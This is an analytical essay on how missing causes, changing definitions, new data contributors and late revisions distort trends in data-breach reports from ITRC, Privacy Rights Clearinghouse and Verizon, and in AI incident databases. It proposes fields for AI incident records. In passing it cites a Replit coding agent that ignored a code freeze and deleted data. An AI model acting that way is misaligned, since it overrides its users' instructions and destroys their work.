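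The difference seems to come from the word "other". In the 2021 report, the largest of those rows was "Other – not specified". The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2022 Data Breach Report* (2023) split 2021's unexplained cyberattacks into 426 labelled "Other" and 111 labelled "Not Specified", and apparently counted only the second group as missing. For 2022, it listed 26 under "Other" and 727 under "Not Specified". So part of the sudden drop in disclosure was probably a change in labelling.

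The combined share of the two labels rose more steadily, from 15% of all compromises in 2020 to 29% in 2021 and 42% in 2022. Disclosure did get much worse, but on ITRC's original count about 81% of notices in 2020 gave a cause, well short of "nearly every organization".

### Why notices omit the cause

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which works only from filings that government agencies publish, finds a similar trend. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share of breaches with an unknown cause at 33.8% in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6% in 2022. That share is lower than ITRC's partly because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse accepts "hacking" as a cause without needing to know how the hackers got in.

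State law can't explain the rise by itself. Most states don't require companies to describe the attack, as the Identity Theft Resource Center points out, so companies can leave it out. But most states didn't require it in 2020 either.

What states publish has changed more. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 36 states require a report to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 make the reports public. Some of those publish a summary table but not the letter sent to consumers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse got more than half of its 2025 filings from Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon, which don't provide the letters. Maryland tightened its law in 2022 to require details of a breach within ten days, but it published no filings in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

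The share of breaches with a public letter fell from 70% to 62% between 2022 and the first half of 2026, which can explain only part of the rise in unknown causes. If every breach with an unknown cause in 2022 was among the 30% without a public letter, about 75% of that group had an unknown cause (22.6 ÷ 30). At that rate, the group's growth from 30% to 38% of breaches would add about 6 percentage points to the share with unknown causes (8 × 0.75), but the actual rise was 11 points.

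When a breach has no public letter, information about its cause has to come from less informative filings. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports that even among breaches with a letter, the share it couldn't classify has more than doubled since 2022. In 2025 it had letters for 1,647 breaches. Only 17% mentioned a specific method such as phishing or ransomware, while 80% used the phrase "suspicious activity".

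Companies may be writing vaguer letters because they fear lawsuits. The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) notes that some federal courts now require people to show actual harm before they can claim damages for a breach, while others accept a risk of future harm. But ITRC calls its evidence for this explanation anecdotal and says the question needs more research. It also lists Samsung, DoorDash and LastPass among the companies that disclosed little in 2022. These examples show that large companies withheld details, but they don't explain why.

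If fear of lawsuits discourages companies from disclosing causes, those with more to lose in court should disclose less. Comparing publicly traded companies with private ones is a rough test of this. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, 75% of publicly traded companies gave no specific cause in 2024, compared with 69% of private ones. The difference fits the explanation, but it is small and may instead reflect publicly traded companies having more complicated systems to investigate.

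ITRC also suggests that companies don't yet know the cause when they send notices. It cites IBM's estimate that organisations typically take 207 days to identify a breach. That is weak support, because the estimate measures the time before discovery rather than the time companies need afterwards to find the cause. The explanation could matter more in 2026, because California now gives companies 30 days from discovery to notify consumers, and many investigations will still be running at that point.

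### The surge in insider wrongdoing

In the same half-year that 76% of notices gave no attack vector, the Identity Theft Resource Center reported a surge in insider wrongdoing, with 21 cases compared with 3 in all of 2025. It attributed the increase to layoffs at technology companies and recruitment by foreign states. In its podcast *A Peak Behind the Numbers* (2026), the center added that no earlier year had more than three breaches caused by a malicious employee.

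ITRC acknowledged in its full report that better detection might account for part of the jump, in a passage quoted by Digital Transactions' *2026 May Become an Ominous Year for ID Theft* (2026). It left this caveat out of both the press release and the podcast, and neither links any of the 21 cases to a layoff or a foreign government.

Insiders could have caused anywhere from 0.1% to 70% of the 3,322 compromises in 2025. The low figure counts only the 3 attributed to insiders, and the high figure adds all 2,324 whose notices gave no vector. The same reasoning gives a range of 1.2% to 78% for the first half of 2026, which overlaps almost completely with the range for 2025.

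The upper limits are too high if the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) can identify an insider without knowing the method, which it probably can. For example, a notice may report that a former employee took customer files without explaining how. ITRC's glossary defines the threat actor separately from the attack vector and includes employees among the actors, while its table of vectors has no row for insiders. Some of the 21 cases may therefore come from notices without a vector. But ITRC hasn't published how many notices identify an actor, so outsiders can't subtract those notices from the unknowns.

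ITRC's broader categories can also narrow the range. Of the 1,378 notices without a vector in 2026, ITRC classed 972 as cyberattacks and left 402 unclassified. If outsiders carried out all 972, the upper limit falls from 78% to about 24%. For the first half of 2025, the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 H1 Data Breach Report* (2025) lists 965 unspecified cyberattacks and 218 unknown compromises, which gives an upper limit of about 13% under the same assumption. The ranges still overlap. It is also doubtful that outsiders carried out all the cyberattacks, because ITRC's definition covers anyone who uses software or computer technology to compromise a system, and employees can do that too.

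A small number of hidden insider cases in 2025 would be enough to explain the surge. Insiders would have caused 1.2% of that year's compromises if there had been 39 cases instead of 3, and the 36 extra cases would make up only 1.5% of the year's notices without a vector. There are probably hidden cases in 2026 as well, and if the same fraction stayed hidden in both periods, the increase is real.

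Insider breaches may well have become more common, but probably by much less than the sevenfold increase in the Identity Theft Resource Center's (ITRC) counts suggests. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which keeps another breach list, counted 21 insider breaches in 2025, seven times as many as ITRC, and 23 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as ITRC. Its insider code may be broader than ITRC's "wrongdoing", but ITRC's increase still depends heavily on an unusually low count for 2025. The insider share of breaches on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list did rise, from 0.5% to 1.2%, though some of that rise may come from the new sources and rebuilt database it introduced in early 2026.

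### Dropping, spreading or bounding the unknowns

Anyone who wants a percentage from incomplete data has to decide what to do with the gaps. Let N be the number of records, M the number with no recorded cause, and k the number known to have the cause of interest. There are three common methods:

- **Drop the unknowns:** share = k / (N − M)
- **Spread them in proportion to the known cases:** estimated cases = k + M × k / (N − M)
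- **Report bounds:** the share lies between k / N and (k + M) / N

Here are the results for ITRC's insider cases, treating all of them as coming from notices with a vector:

| Method | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 3 of 998 (0.3%) | 21 of 425 (4.9%) | Undisclosed causes have the same mix as disclosed ones |
| Spread | 10 of 3,322 (0.3%) | 89 of 1,803 (4.9%) | The same |
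| Bounds | 0.1% to 70% | 1.2% to 78% | The recorded causes are correct |

Dropping the undisclosed cases and spreading them proportionally across the known causes always give the same percentage. Spreading is more misleading because it produces a count of 89 insider cases when only 21 were disclosed. Dropping needs no assumption if the claim is only about notices that disclosed a cause, but readers will usually take it as a claim about all breaches. ITRC compares 3 cases with 21 directly, which uses the lower bound in both periods, as if no undisclosed case involved an insider.

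Statisticians call data *missing at random* if, among otherwise similar records, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Dropping and spreading are safe only if causes are missing in this way across the whole list. ITRC's own figures for the first half of 2025 show that they aren't:

| Category | Compromises | Without a specific vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1,348 | 965 | 72% |
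| System and human errors | 129 | 7 | 5% |
| Physical attacks | 34 | 1 | 3% |
| Unknown | 218 | 218 | 100% |

Errors make up 122 of the 541 notices with a vector, or 22.6%. An analyst who dropped the notices without a vector would conclude that errors caused 22.6% of all compromises. That is impossible under ITRC's classification, because errors would account for only 20% of compromises (347 of 1,732) even if all 218 unknown ones were errors, and for 7% if none were.

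This pattern is unsurprising, since someone who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong person can usually explain what happened, while an intruder with a stolen password may leave few traces. Embarrassment probably matters too. A company that ignored a security update for months has more reason to keep quiet than one that lost a laptop in a burglary.

Spreading the unknowns within each category would assign the 965 unspecified cyberattacks only to phishing, ransomware and other kinds of cyberattack, which removes the impossible result for errors. But it still assumes that victims of phishing and ransomware are equally likely to disclose the type of attack. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found letters that described "encryption" or "network disruption" without using the word ransomware, so its count of 111 letters mentioning ransomware almost certainly understates the number of ransomware cases.

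Missing causes can also create a false decline. The HIPAA Journal reports that cyberattacks fell by 7.8%, or about 105, from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the number of compromises that the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) couldn't classify rose from 218 to 402. If about 105 of those 184 additional compromises were cyberattacks, then cyberattacks didn't fall. ITRC's *H1 2022 Data Breach Analysis* (2022) had already warned that the declines it reported could be an illusion.

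Bounds avoid these mistakes, but they are often too wide to be useful. The gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of records with a missing cause, so in the first half of 2026 it was 76 percentage points for every cause on the list.

The best way to narrow these bounds is to investigate a sample of the undisclosed cases. Suppose ITRC picked 100 of the 1,378 notices at random, persuaded those companies to explain what happened, and found that insiders caused two of the breaches. The 95% confidence interval for the insider share of undisclosed cases would run from about 0.6% to 7%. Adding the 21 known cases gives an overall share between 1.6% and 6.5%, compared with 1.2% to 78% without the sample. It would be hard to get all 100 companies to answer, and those that refuse may be the ones with something to hide.

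### The same gaps in AI incident data

AI databases face the same problem, usually without even a legal notice to work from. In 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources don't establish whether safety controls worked. For these, Kumar and colleagues specify that the lack of any mention of a safety control in a source isn't evidence that there was none.

That leaves 97 records with an answer, and they are unlikely to be typical. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work, since an agent that asks permission and is refused rarely makes the news. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls failed in 80 of the 97. Dropping the unknowns would give a failure rate of 82%, while the bounds would run from 16% to 97%. Kumar and colleagues sensibly leave this field out of their statistics.

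Tool access is unknown in every record, so no method works. Dropping the unknowns leaves nothing to count, spreading them in proportion to the known cases means dividing by zero, and the bounds are no narrower than 0% to 100%.

The 113 records whose trigger falls under "other" are different because the curators know what triggered these events. If the curators applied the families correctly, an analyst counting misuse can leave these records out of the upper bound. Treating them as unknown would needlessly raise that bound by 23 percentage points. ITRC's figures for 2020 and 2021 contain the opposite error, because they include unspecified causes under "Other" and so no longer count them as missing.

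### Four reasons for an empty field

A field can be empty for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Value | Meaning | Example | What an analyst should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The available evidence doesn't settle the question | Why the Replit agent ignored the freeze | Include the record in the bounds |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | The attacker's motive in the Replit deletion | Remove the record from the denominator |
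| Withheld | Somebody knows the answer and won't publish it | The organisations that Anthropic declined to name | Include it in the bounds and ask for the answer |
| Not yet investigated | Nobody has finished looking | The cause of the Hugging Face breach in late July 2026 | Include it in the bounds for now and check again later |

AIR already separates one of these from the rest. Kumar and colleagues map its records to a list of security risks for AI agents, and they mark 36 records as out of scope instead of leaving the field blank. Most of those involve physical systems such as robots, which the list wasn't written for. If the field were blank, a reader might think the curators had forgotten them.

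Suppose a database holds 100 AI incidents, and we want to know how many happened because an agent lacked a human approval step. The sources contain the answer for 30 incidents, and in 12 of those the agent lacked the step. The other 70 fields are blank, so the share could be anywhere from 12% to 82%.

Suppose the coders had recorded why each field was empty. In 40 incidents the AI only produced text, so there was no action to approve. Of the other empty fields, 10 are unknown, 12 withheld and 8 not yet investigated. Removing the 40 leaves 60 relevant incidents, and the range becomes 20% to 70%. If the 8 investigations finish and 2 of them find a missing approval step, the range narrows to between 23% and 60%. A regulator would also know which 12 companies had withheld the information and could ask them for it.

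Coders who rely on public sources can't always tell these reasons apart. A company that says nothing about a cause may be hiding it or still looking for it. "Withheld" should therefore require evidence, such as a redaction or a refusal to comment, and "not yet investigated" should require a sign that an investigation is planned or under way. Otherwise coders should use "unknown", even if they have a strong suspicion. They can record a reasoned guess separately, as GMF allows with its "potential" label.

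Even imperfect labels would help with the dispute over breach notices. ITRC's "Not Specified" and "Unknown" categories don't distinguish a company that fears a lawsuit from one that is still investigating. Many of the missing causes should appear in later filings if slow investigations are the main reason, but most will stay missing if companies are withholding them.

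## How a trend can appear when the risk has not changed

A database can have the right cause in every record and still produce a misleading trend. By 2015, several security companies were reporting alarming increases in data breaches. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested whether the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list supported those reports. The list then held 4,571 US breaches since 2005, 2,253 of which had a count of the sensitive records exposed. The researchers' models showed no increase in the size or frequency of those breaches over the decade.

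### Why yearly averages jump around

The breaches ranged from a few records to 130 million. Most were small and a handful were enormous. Statisticians call this distribution *heavy-tailed* because extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Edwards and colleagues tried more than 20 distributions and found that only the *log-normal* fitted the sizes, meaning the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Log-normal distributions often arise when things grow by a percentage of their current size, as companies do. The researchers suggest that breach sizes may simply reflect how many records companies hold.

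In a log-normal distribution, the mean can be far above the median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For malicious breaches, such as hacking and insider theft, the fitted median is 3,141 records, and the variance of the logarithm of breach size, σ², is about 10.8. The mean is therefore about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median, and only about one breach in 20 is larger than the mean. In the long run, the largest 1% of breaches would contain about 83% of the records.

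The list gained about 73 malicious breaches with known sizes each year, so about half of years would have no breach from that top 1%. A year with one has a much higher average than a year without, even if companies were equally secure in both. The 79% fall in the Identity Theft Resource Center's count of victim notices in 2025 is an example of this kind of swing.

The number of breaches per day is less erratic. If breaches happened independently and at a constant rate, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The actual counts varied more than that and fitted a negative binomial distribution, which can arise when the underlying rate itself varies. For example, different groups of attackers may be active at different times, or companies may wait until Fridays or the days before holidays to announce bad news.

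To look for a trend, Edwards and colleagues built models in which the typical size or the daily frequency could change over time, and compared them with models in which it stayed constant. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

BIC = k × log(n) − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. A model with a trend always fits at least as well as one without, but it has to fit better by enough to make up for its extra parameters. The constant model scored best for the size and frequency of both malicious and negligent breaches. Breaches of at least 500,000 records showed no significant trend either.

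This doesn't prove that nothing changed, because breach sizes vary so much that the test could miss a moderate trend. A rough calculation from the published spread of sizes and the 781 malicious breaches suggests that even if the typical malicious breach had grown by 10% a year, nearly tripling over the period, the test would still have had about an even chance of selecting the constant model.

Other researchers did find increases. Maochao Xu and colleagues reported in 2018 that hacking breaches on the same list had become more frequent between 2005 and 2017, though not larger. Spencer Wheatley, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette looked only at breaches of more than 50,000 records and found in 2016 that giant breaches made up a growing share of these. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Edwards and colleagues. Xu's data cover two more years and leave out insider theft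 and card fraud, which Edwards and colleagues grouped with hacking.

Edwards's team also tested the security company Symantec's claim that exposed records increased 493% from 2012 to 2013. That figure included a breach at the data broker Court Ventures, which early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1 million. With the correction, the increase was 282%. In 10,000 simulations with no underlying trend, increases of that size appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons, so Symantec's figure was weak evidence that the danger had grown.

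Symantec had also reported 62% more breaches. Edwards and colleagues say that a jump like this appeared in 14% of the simulated comparisons, but that is hard to reconcile with their published parameters, which imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16. A 62% jump should then almost never happen by chance. The heavy tail explains erratic totals of exposed records, but a large change in the number of breaches usually needs another explanation, such as a real change in risk or a change in how people collect and define the data.

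### New definitions

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) says that 68% of breaches involved a "human element", such as an employee making a mistake or falling for a phishing email, down from 74% in the previous edition. The figure fell because Verizon had removed malicious insiders from the measure, since awareness training won't stop someone who intends to steal data. Under the old definition, it would have risen slightly, to 76%, so the drop is not evidence that staff had become more careful.

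Verizon published both figures and redrew its chart of earlier years using the new definition, so readers could see that the apparent fall of six percentage points came from the change in definition.

A similar change affects one of the main findings of the 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon tracks the first step in each breach that it can identify. The share of these first steps that exploited software vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31%, while the share that involved credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, fell from 22% to 13%.

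For this edition, Verizon added pretexting to the list of first steps. In pretexting, an attacker tells a made-up story in a live exchange, for instance by phoning a help desk and pretending to be an employee who needs a new password. If the attacker then logs in with that password, the breach involves both pretexting and credential abuse, but only one can be the first step. Without the new category, credential abuse's share would have been 16%. The change accounts for three of the nine percentage points, and the other six need another explanation.

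Credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39% of the same breaches, which makes it more common overall than exploiting vulnerabilities, so those six points don't mean that attackers have lost interest in passwords. A company that read only the figures for first steps might wrongly decide to postpone better login checks.

New coding rules have affected other figures in the 2026 edition too. Network devices, such as routers and firewalls, were involved in 5% of breaches, roughly triple the previous edition's share of 1.5% under the same rules. The 2025 edition had originally reported 0.3%, because Verizon then counted some remote-access devices as servers instead of network devices. Comparing 5% with 0.3% would make the increase look about seventeenfold.

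No such corrected figure exists for service interruptions. Coders used to record mainly that ransomware had encrypted a victim's data and didn't consistently record the downtime, which they now record more fully. Verizon attributes the rise in interruptions partly to this change and partly to an increase in large ransomware outages, such as the one that disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer for weeks. Without knowing how much each contributed, we can't tell how much interruptions actually increased.

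Overlapping definitions can also make one trend look like two. In its 2026 report, Verizon reported that the share of breaches involving a third party rose from 30% to 48%. Since 2024, this measure has included breaches that exploited vulnerabilities in a supplier's software. Many of the same breaches therefore contribute to both this rise and the rise in vulnerability exploitation, so the two are not independent signs of growing danger.

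### New contributors

Percentages can change even when the definitions stay the same, because different organisations supply the cases. Verizon's Miscellaneous Errors pattern covers accidents such as sending letters to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet. Its share of breaches fell from 25% to 8% in two years:

| Edition | Confirmed breaches | Share from errors | Number from errors |
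|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25% | about 2,660 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12% | about 1,460 |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 8% | 1,750 |

The 2025 total comes from Verizon's *2025 DBIR Healthcare Snapshot* (2025). The first two numbers in the last column are estimates from the rounded percentages.

Verizon linked the high 2024 figure, like the rise in breaches involving internal actors, to its new contributors that collect mandatory breach notifications. It saw the figure as support for its suspicion that errors are more common than press reports and incident-response work suggest. This makes sense, because a company may hire forensic investigators after a hack but has little reason to hire them after posting a letter to the wrong address.

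For the 2026 edition, Verizon again expanded its contributors and collected much more data in bulk on ransomware groups and large extortion and espionage campaigns. These sources include many hacking incidents but few errors such as misdirected letters. The share of breaches caused by errors fell by about a third, even though their number rose by about 20%. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that companies had become better at preventing errors.

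The earlier fall, from 25% to 12%, is harder to explain. The number of error breaches dropped by about 45% while the total grew by 15%, so extra hacking cases can't fully explain the fall. Companies may have made fewer mistakes, or the notification bodies may have supplied fewer cases. The second seems more likely, because adding those bodies had apparently raised the figure so much, but confirming it would require a breakdown by contributor.

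Verizon gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points for its full set of breaches. That covers chance differences between samples drawn in the same way, but not the effect of drawing them from different places, which Verizon discusses separately as sampling bias. Verizon also warns that its data may overrepresent very common types of breach, such as ransomware, because so many samples of them are available.

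New contributors can even reverse the apparent direction of a trend. In Verizon's 2026 edition, the median ransom payment fell by 7%, from $150,000 in 2024 to $139,875 in 2025. Comparing the 2025 figure with the previous edition would instead show a 22% increase, because that edition gave the 2024 median as $115,000. Verizon recalculated the 2024 median after adding contributors that handle ransom payments, negotiate with attackers or track their cryptocurrency wallets.

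That fall is more credible than most one-year changes because the median had also dropped from 2023 to 2024, in both the old sample and the new one, which is three or four times larger. A change in contributors can't explain the earlier drop, since it appears within each sample, but the two samples could still share a bias.

### The mix of records behind AI harm rates

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) shows how the same problem affects AI data. Whether its records involve realised harm depends largely on how the events became public, according to Kumar and colleagues:

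| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Realised harm occurred in 89% of the records in the first two groups together and in 2% of those in the last two. If f is the fraction of records that come from the first two groups, then:

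share with realised harm = f × 89% + (1 − f) × 2%

Suppose the first two groups make up 25% of the records one year and 50% the next. The share with realised harm will rise from about 23% to about 45%, even if the share within each pair of groups stays the same. The mix could change because agents caused more harm, or equally because security researchers published less. Kumar and colleagues chart the yearly shares to show the changing mix and warn against reading them as a trend in risk. Their data for 2026 also stop on 5 September.

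Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, 24% involved realised harm. That share rises to 31% without the 75 records from the security blog Embrace the Red, none of which involved realised harm, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. If the blog published nothing for a year, agents would therefore appear to have become more harmful even if the risk had not changed.

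The mix also affects comparisons between types of agent. AIR sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. An assistant acts within an exchange a user has started. An approval-gated agent must ask before taking a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent, such as Replit's, can take several such actions without asking while it works on a user's task. A fully autonomous agent acts without anyone checking at the time. In the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents.

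Disclosures and demonstrations rarely involve realised harm, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. They make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents, so a higher rate of realised harm in the second group would not by itself show that autonomy makes agents much more dangerous.

*Standardisation* shows what the shares would be if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records. The analyst works out the share with realised harm for each combination of autonomy level and disclosure route, then averages these shares using the same weights for every level. For fully autonomous agents, using the mix of all 487 records, the calculation is:

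0.226 × 17/17 + 0.189 × 13/16 + 0.409 × 1/20 + 0.177 × 1/6 ≈ 0.43

The first number in each product is a disclosure route's share of the whole catalogue, and the fraction is the share of fully autonomous agents' records from that route with realised harm. The results for all four levels are:

| Level of autonomy | Raw share, 336 records | Standardised share, same 336 records | Standardised share, all 487 records |
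|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 35% | 42% |
| Approval-gated | 8% | 41% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 33% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 43% | 45% |

Kumar and colleagues published the first and last columns, which aren't directly comparable because the last adds 151 records, including some about robots and driverless vehicles and others in which the AI was the target of an attack. The middle column applies their weights to the detailed counts they published for the original 336 records, and shows that standardisation narrows the range considerably even without the extra records.

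The standardised levels are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on which mix of records is used. They would range from 22% to 32% with the mix of the 336 records instead of the full catalogue's. Some levels rest on very little data. The approval-gated group has only one attack seen in the wild and one safety failure, both with realised harm. If the attack had caused no harm, the group's 41% in the middle column would be 19%.

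Standardisation also does not prove that autonomy is safe. Fully autonomous agents may have more records from real incidents because they cause more of them. If so, giving every level of autonomy the same mix of records removes part of the effect we want to measure. To find out, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind people were using and how often each kind caused harm.

### Are AI incidents rising?

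In the opening example, AI incidents rose by 55% in Stanford HAI's figures, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase. If incidents happened independently at a constant rate, the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 24 (√(233 + 362)), but the actual difference was 129. A gap that large would be unusual even if incidents came in clusters that doubled the normal variation.

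A rise in incidents per use is much harder to establish, because AI use would have to have grown by less than 55%. Verizon reports that the share of employees in its contributors' data who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. If all AI use had tripled like this, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by about half (1.55 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.52).

This comparison is rough. Verizon counts anyone who accesses an AI platform at least once every 15 days as a regular user, so its figure doesn't show how much each person used AI. It is also weak evidence about people making deepfakes at home. Still, incidents per use could have risen only if the relevant use grew much more slowly than it did in those companies.

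Media attention could also explain the increase, because the AI Incident Database (AIID) relies mainly on news reports. More journalists now write about AI, and a story about a familiar kind of fraud may mention a chatbot that an earlier reporter would have left out.

Researchers could test this with events that companies must report whether or not the press is interested. In the US, for example, operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. Researchers could take crashes that met the same reporting threshold in both years and check what share of each year's crashes appeared in the AIID. If the share rose from 5% to 8%, some of the increase in recorded incidents would probably come from better coverage. Driverless cars attract unusual attention, so the result might not apply to chatbots.

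Late entries would normally make the latest year look too low, because editors have had less time to find its incidents. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index gave 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition described the 233 incidents in 2024 as a 56.4% increase, which implies that the count for 2023 had grown to about 149. That percentage compares a first count with one that had an extra year to grow. Comparing the two first counts, 123 and 233, gives an increase of 89%.

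The latest comparison seems to avoid this problem. The 2026 edition gives the same figure for 2024 as the 2025 edition did, 233, so both 233 and 362 are apparently first counts. A recount would probably raise both. For instance, the AIID's entry for the 2024 stabbing in Zürich appeared months after Stanford HAI published its latest figures.

Recorded AI incidents increased by more than chance or late entries can easily explain. We can't tell from the count whether using AI became more dangerous, because the number of users and the amount of press coverage also changed.

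### Totals that change after publication

Revisions matter most when the trend is small. The Identity Theft Resource Center revised its count of 2025 notices up by 7%, from 278.8 million to 297.5 million, which only changes the fall from 2024 from 79% to 78%. But if the first count for another year were 290 million, it would be a 4% increase on the original 2025 figure and a 2.5% fall from the revised one.

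Because a few breaches are far larger than the rest, a correction to one can change the total more than all the other corrections combined. A total dominated by one breach is therefore only as reliable as the estimate for that breach. The Court Ventures correction removed nearly 197 million records, more than ten times the net change in the 2025 notices.

Published figures for the same year sometimes disagree without an obvious reason. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* put 12% of breaches in its Basic Web Application Attacks pattern, which covers relatively simple attacks on websites and online services. The 2026 edition gives 18% for that same year and 10% for the following year. Depending on which earlier figure is correct, the share fell by either two or eight percentage points.

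The original 12% is probably right, because the five main patterns in the 2025 edition add up to 100%, while the 2026 edition's figures for that year add up to 107%. Verizon also reports that the *number* of breaches in this pattern rose significantly in 2026, though it says its contributors may have become better at seeing such attacks. The pattern's share still fell because the total number of breaches grew faster.

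### Making the years comparable

The most useful correction is to divide incidents by exposure, using a measure that matches the harm. For bad medical advice, that could be the number of health conversations with chatbots, and for deleted files, the number of tasks people gave coding agents. If the estimates of exposure are rough, analysts can at least publish how much use would have to grow to account for the rise in incidents. For example, they could report that incidents per use rose unless use grew by more than 55%, which others can check when better data appear.

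When sources change, analysts can limit the count to incidents from a *fixed panel* of contributors that reported in every year. Suppose a forensics firm and a notification authority each supply 1,000 breaches. Errors cause 5% of the firm's breaches and 45% of the authority's, so the combined share is 25%. The next year, the authority stops contributing and the firm's share stays at 5%, so the combined share falls to 5%. A fixed panel would include only the firm and would correctly show no change, with 5% in both years.

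Verizon already reasons this way about some of its data on software updates. The number of vulnerability records in one partner's data grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. Verizon was comfortable comparing the totals because the number of organisations in the data had barely changed. A true panel would use the *same* organisations each year, since the organisations can change even when their number stays the same.

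A fixed panel becomes less representative as it ages. A panel of AI news sources from 2022 would miss specialist security blogs that started later, and some of its sources would close. Database maintainers could choose a new panel every few years and run it alongside the old one for a year. They should still publish the count from all sources, since new sources may be the first to report a new kind of harm.

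Standardisation is an alternative when no single source reports every year but the same types of source do. AIR's curators could give field incidents, safety failures, disclosures and demonstrations the same weight in every year. Any change in the share of records with realised harm would then have to come from within those groups. Each group needs enough records for this to work, and the approval-gated figure, which rests on two cases, illustrates the problem with having too few.

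Frozen snapshots deal with late entries and revisions. Kumar and colleagues prepared a frozen copy of the catalogue with the code for their results, so others can reproduce the figures even after AIR has grown. A database that publishes a snapshot every January could compare the first count for 2026 with the first count for 2025, then compare both years again twelve months later. If the two comparisons disagree, either the editors' speed or the flow of late reports has changed.

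Counts of the same age can still differ in completeness. If a database's maintainers hire more editors in 2026, their first count for that year will be more complete than their first count for 2025. They can detect this by recording when they added each incident and checking how many they added within, say, three months of the event.

When the rules change, it is safest to recode all the old records. If that is too much work, coders can label an *overlap sample* under both the old and the new rules. Suppose they label 300 AI incidents this way, and the new rules move 36 into misuse and 6 out of it. The share labelled as misuse then rises by 10 percentage points (30 ÷ 300). If misuse in the whole database rises by 12 points in the year of the change, most of that rise probably comes from the new rules.

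The sample must be large enough to support the claim. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the new rules is about 6 to 14 points, so the true value of the remainder, estimated at 2 points, could easily be zero. The coders should also draw incidents from both before and after the change. If deepfakes become more common after the change, for example, a new rule about them will affect more incidents, and a sample of only older incidents would underestimate its effect.

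## What an AI incident record should contain

Eleven fields in an incident record would prevent most of the errors that breach analysts and AI researchers have run into. The table shows what a coder enters in each field and the mistake that becomes likely if the field is missing.

| Field | What the coder enters | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and linked reports | What counts as one incident here, with links to every report of it | Counting one event several times |
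| Disclosure route | How the event became public | Mistaking a busy year for security researchers for a dangerous one |
| Realised or potential harm | Whether a real party suffered harm | Counting a demonstration as an injury |
| Who acted, and with what intent | The people involved, and whether they acted deliberately | Treating all human involvement as misuse |
| The AI system's role | Whether it acted, was the target, or gave output that a person acted on | Blaming an agent for what a person did |
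| What failed | The behaviour that went wrong, if any | Inventing a technical fault when the system worked as designed |
| Contributing factors | Every known condition that made the incident possible, likelier or worse | Having to choose one root cause |
| Evidence and confidence | A source passage for each causal label, and how sure the coder is | Repeating a guess as a finding |
| Type of missing value | Unknown, not applicable, withheld or not yet investigated | Treating silence as "no" |
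| Codebook version | The rules in force, and the person or model that applied them | Mistaking new rules for a new trend |
| Date of last revision | When the record last changed, and why | Relying on an early account that later evidence contradicts |

Counting database entries as incidents can produce large errors. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

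The harm field needs an "unknown" value as much as the causal fields do. In an early set of labels on the AI Incident Database, coders recorded harm in 41 incidents, a near miss in 15 and "unclear/unknown" in 44. If they had been allowed only "harm" or "near miss", they could have recorded anywhere from 41 to 85 harmful incidents.

Coders should record what failed separately from the contributing factors. They can often observe that an agent deleted a file, but they usually have to infer why. Turri and Dzombak warn in *Why We Need to Know More* that taxonomies built mainly on observable features oversimplify incidents and make their causes hard to find. Observable features are still worth recording. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Turri and Dzombak use as a model, thorough descriptions of what people observed help analysts work out causes later.

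*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) offers a useful precedent for the evidence field. Its coding scheme, designed for insurance claims over AI losses, includes a written rationale for each score. It also lists the evidence available from public sources and the evidence a claim would still need, so investigators know what to ask for.

The codebook field should cover automatic labels too. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of AIR's records to a list of security risks for AI agents, and in 175 of them every label came from a written rule rather than a curator's reading of the case. AIR stores the origin of each label, so curators can find the affected records if a rule turns out to be wrong.

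### A filled-in example

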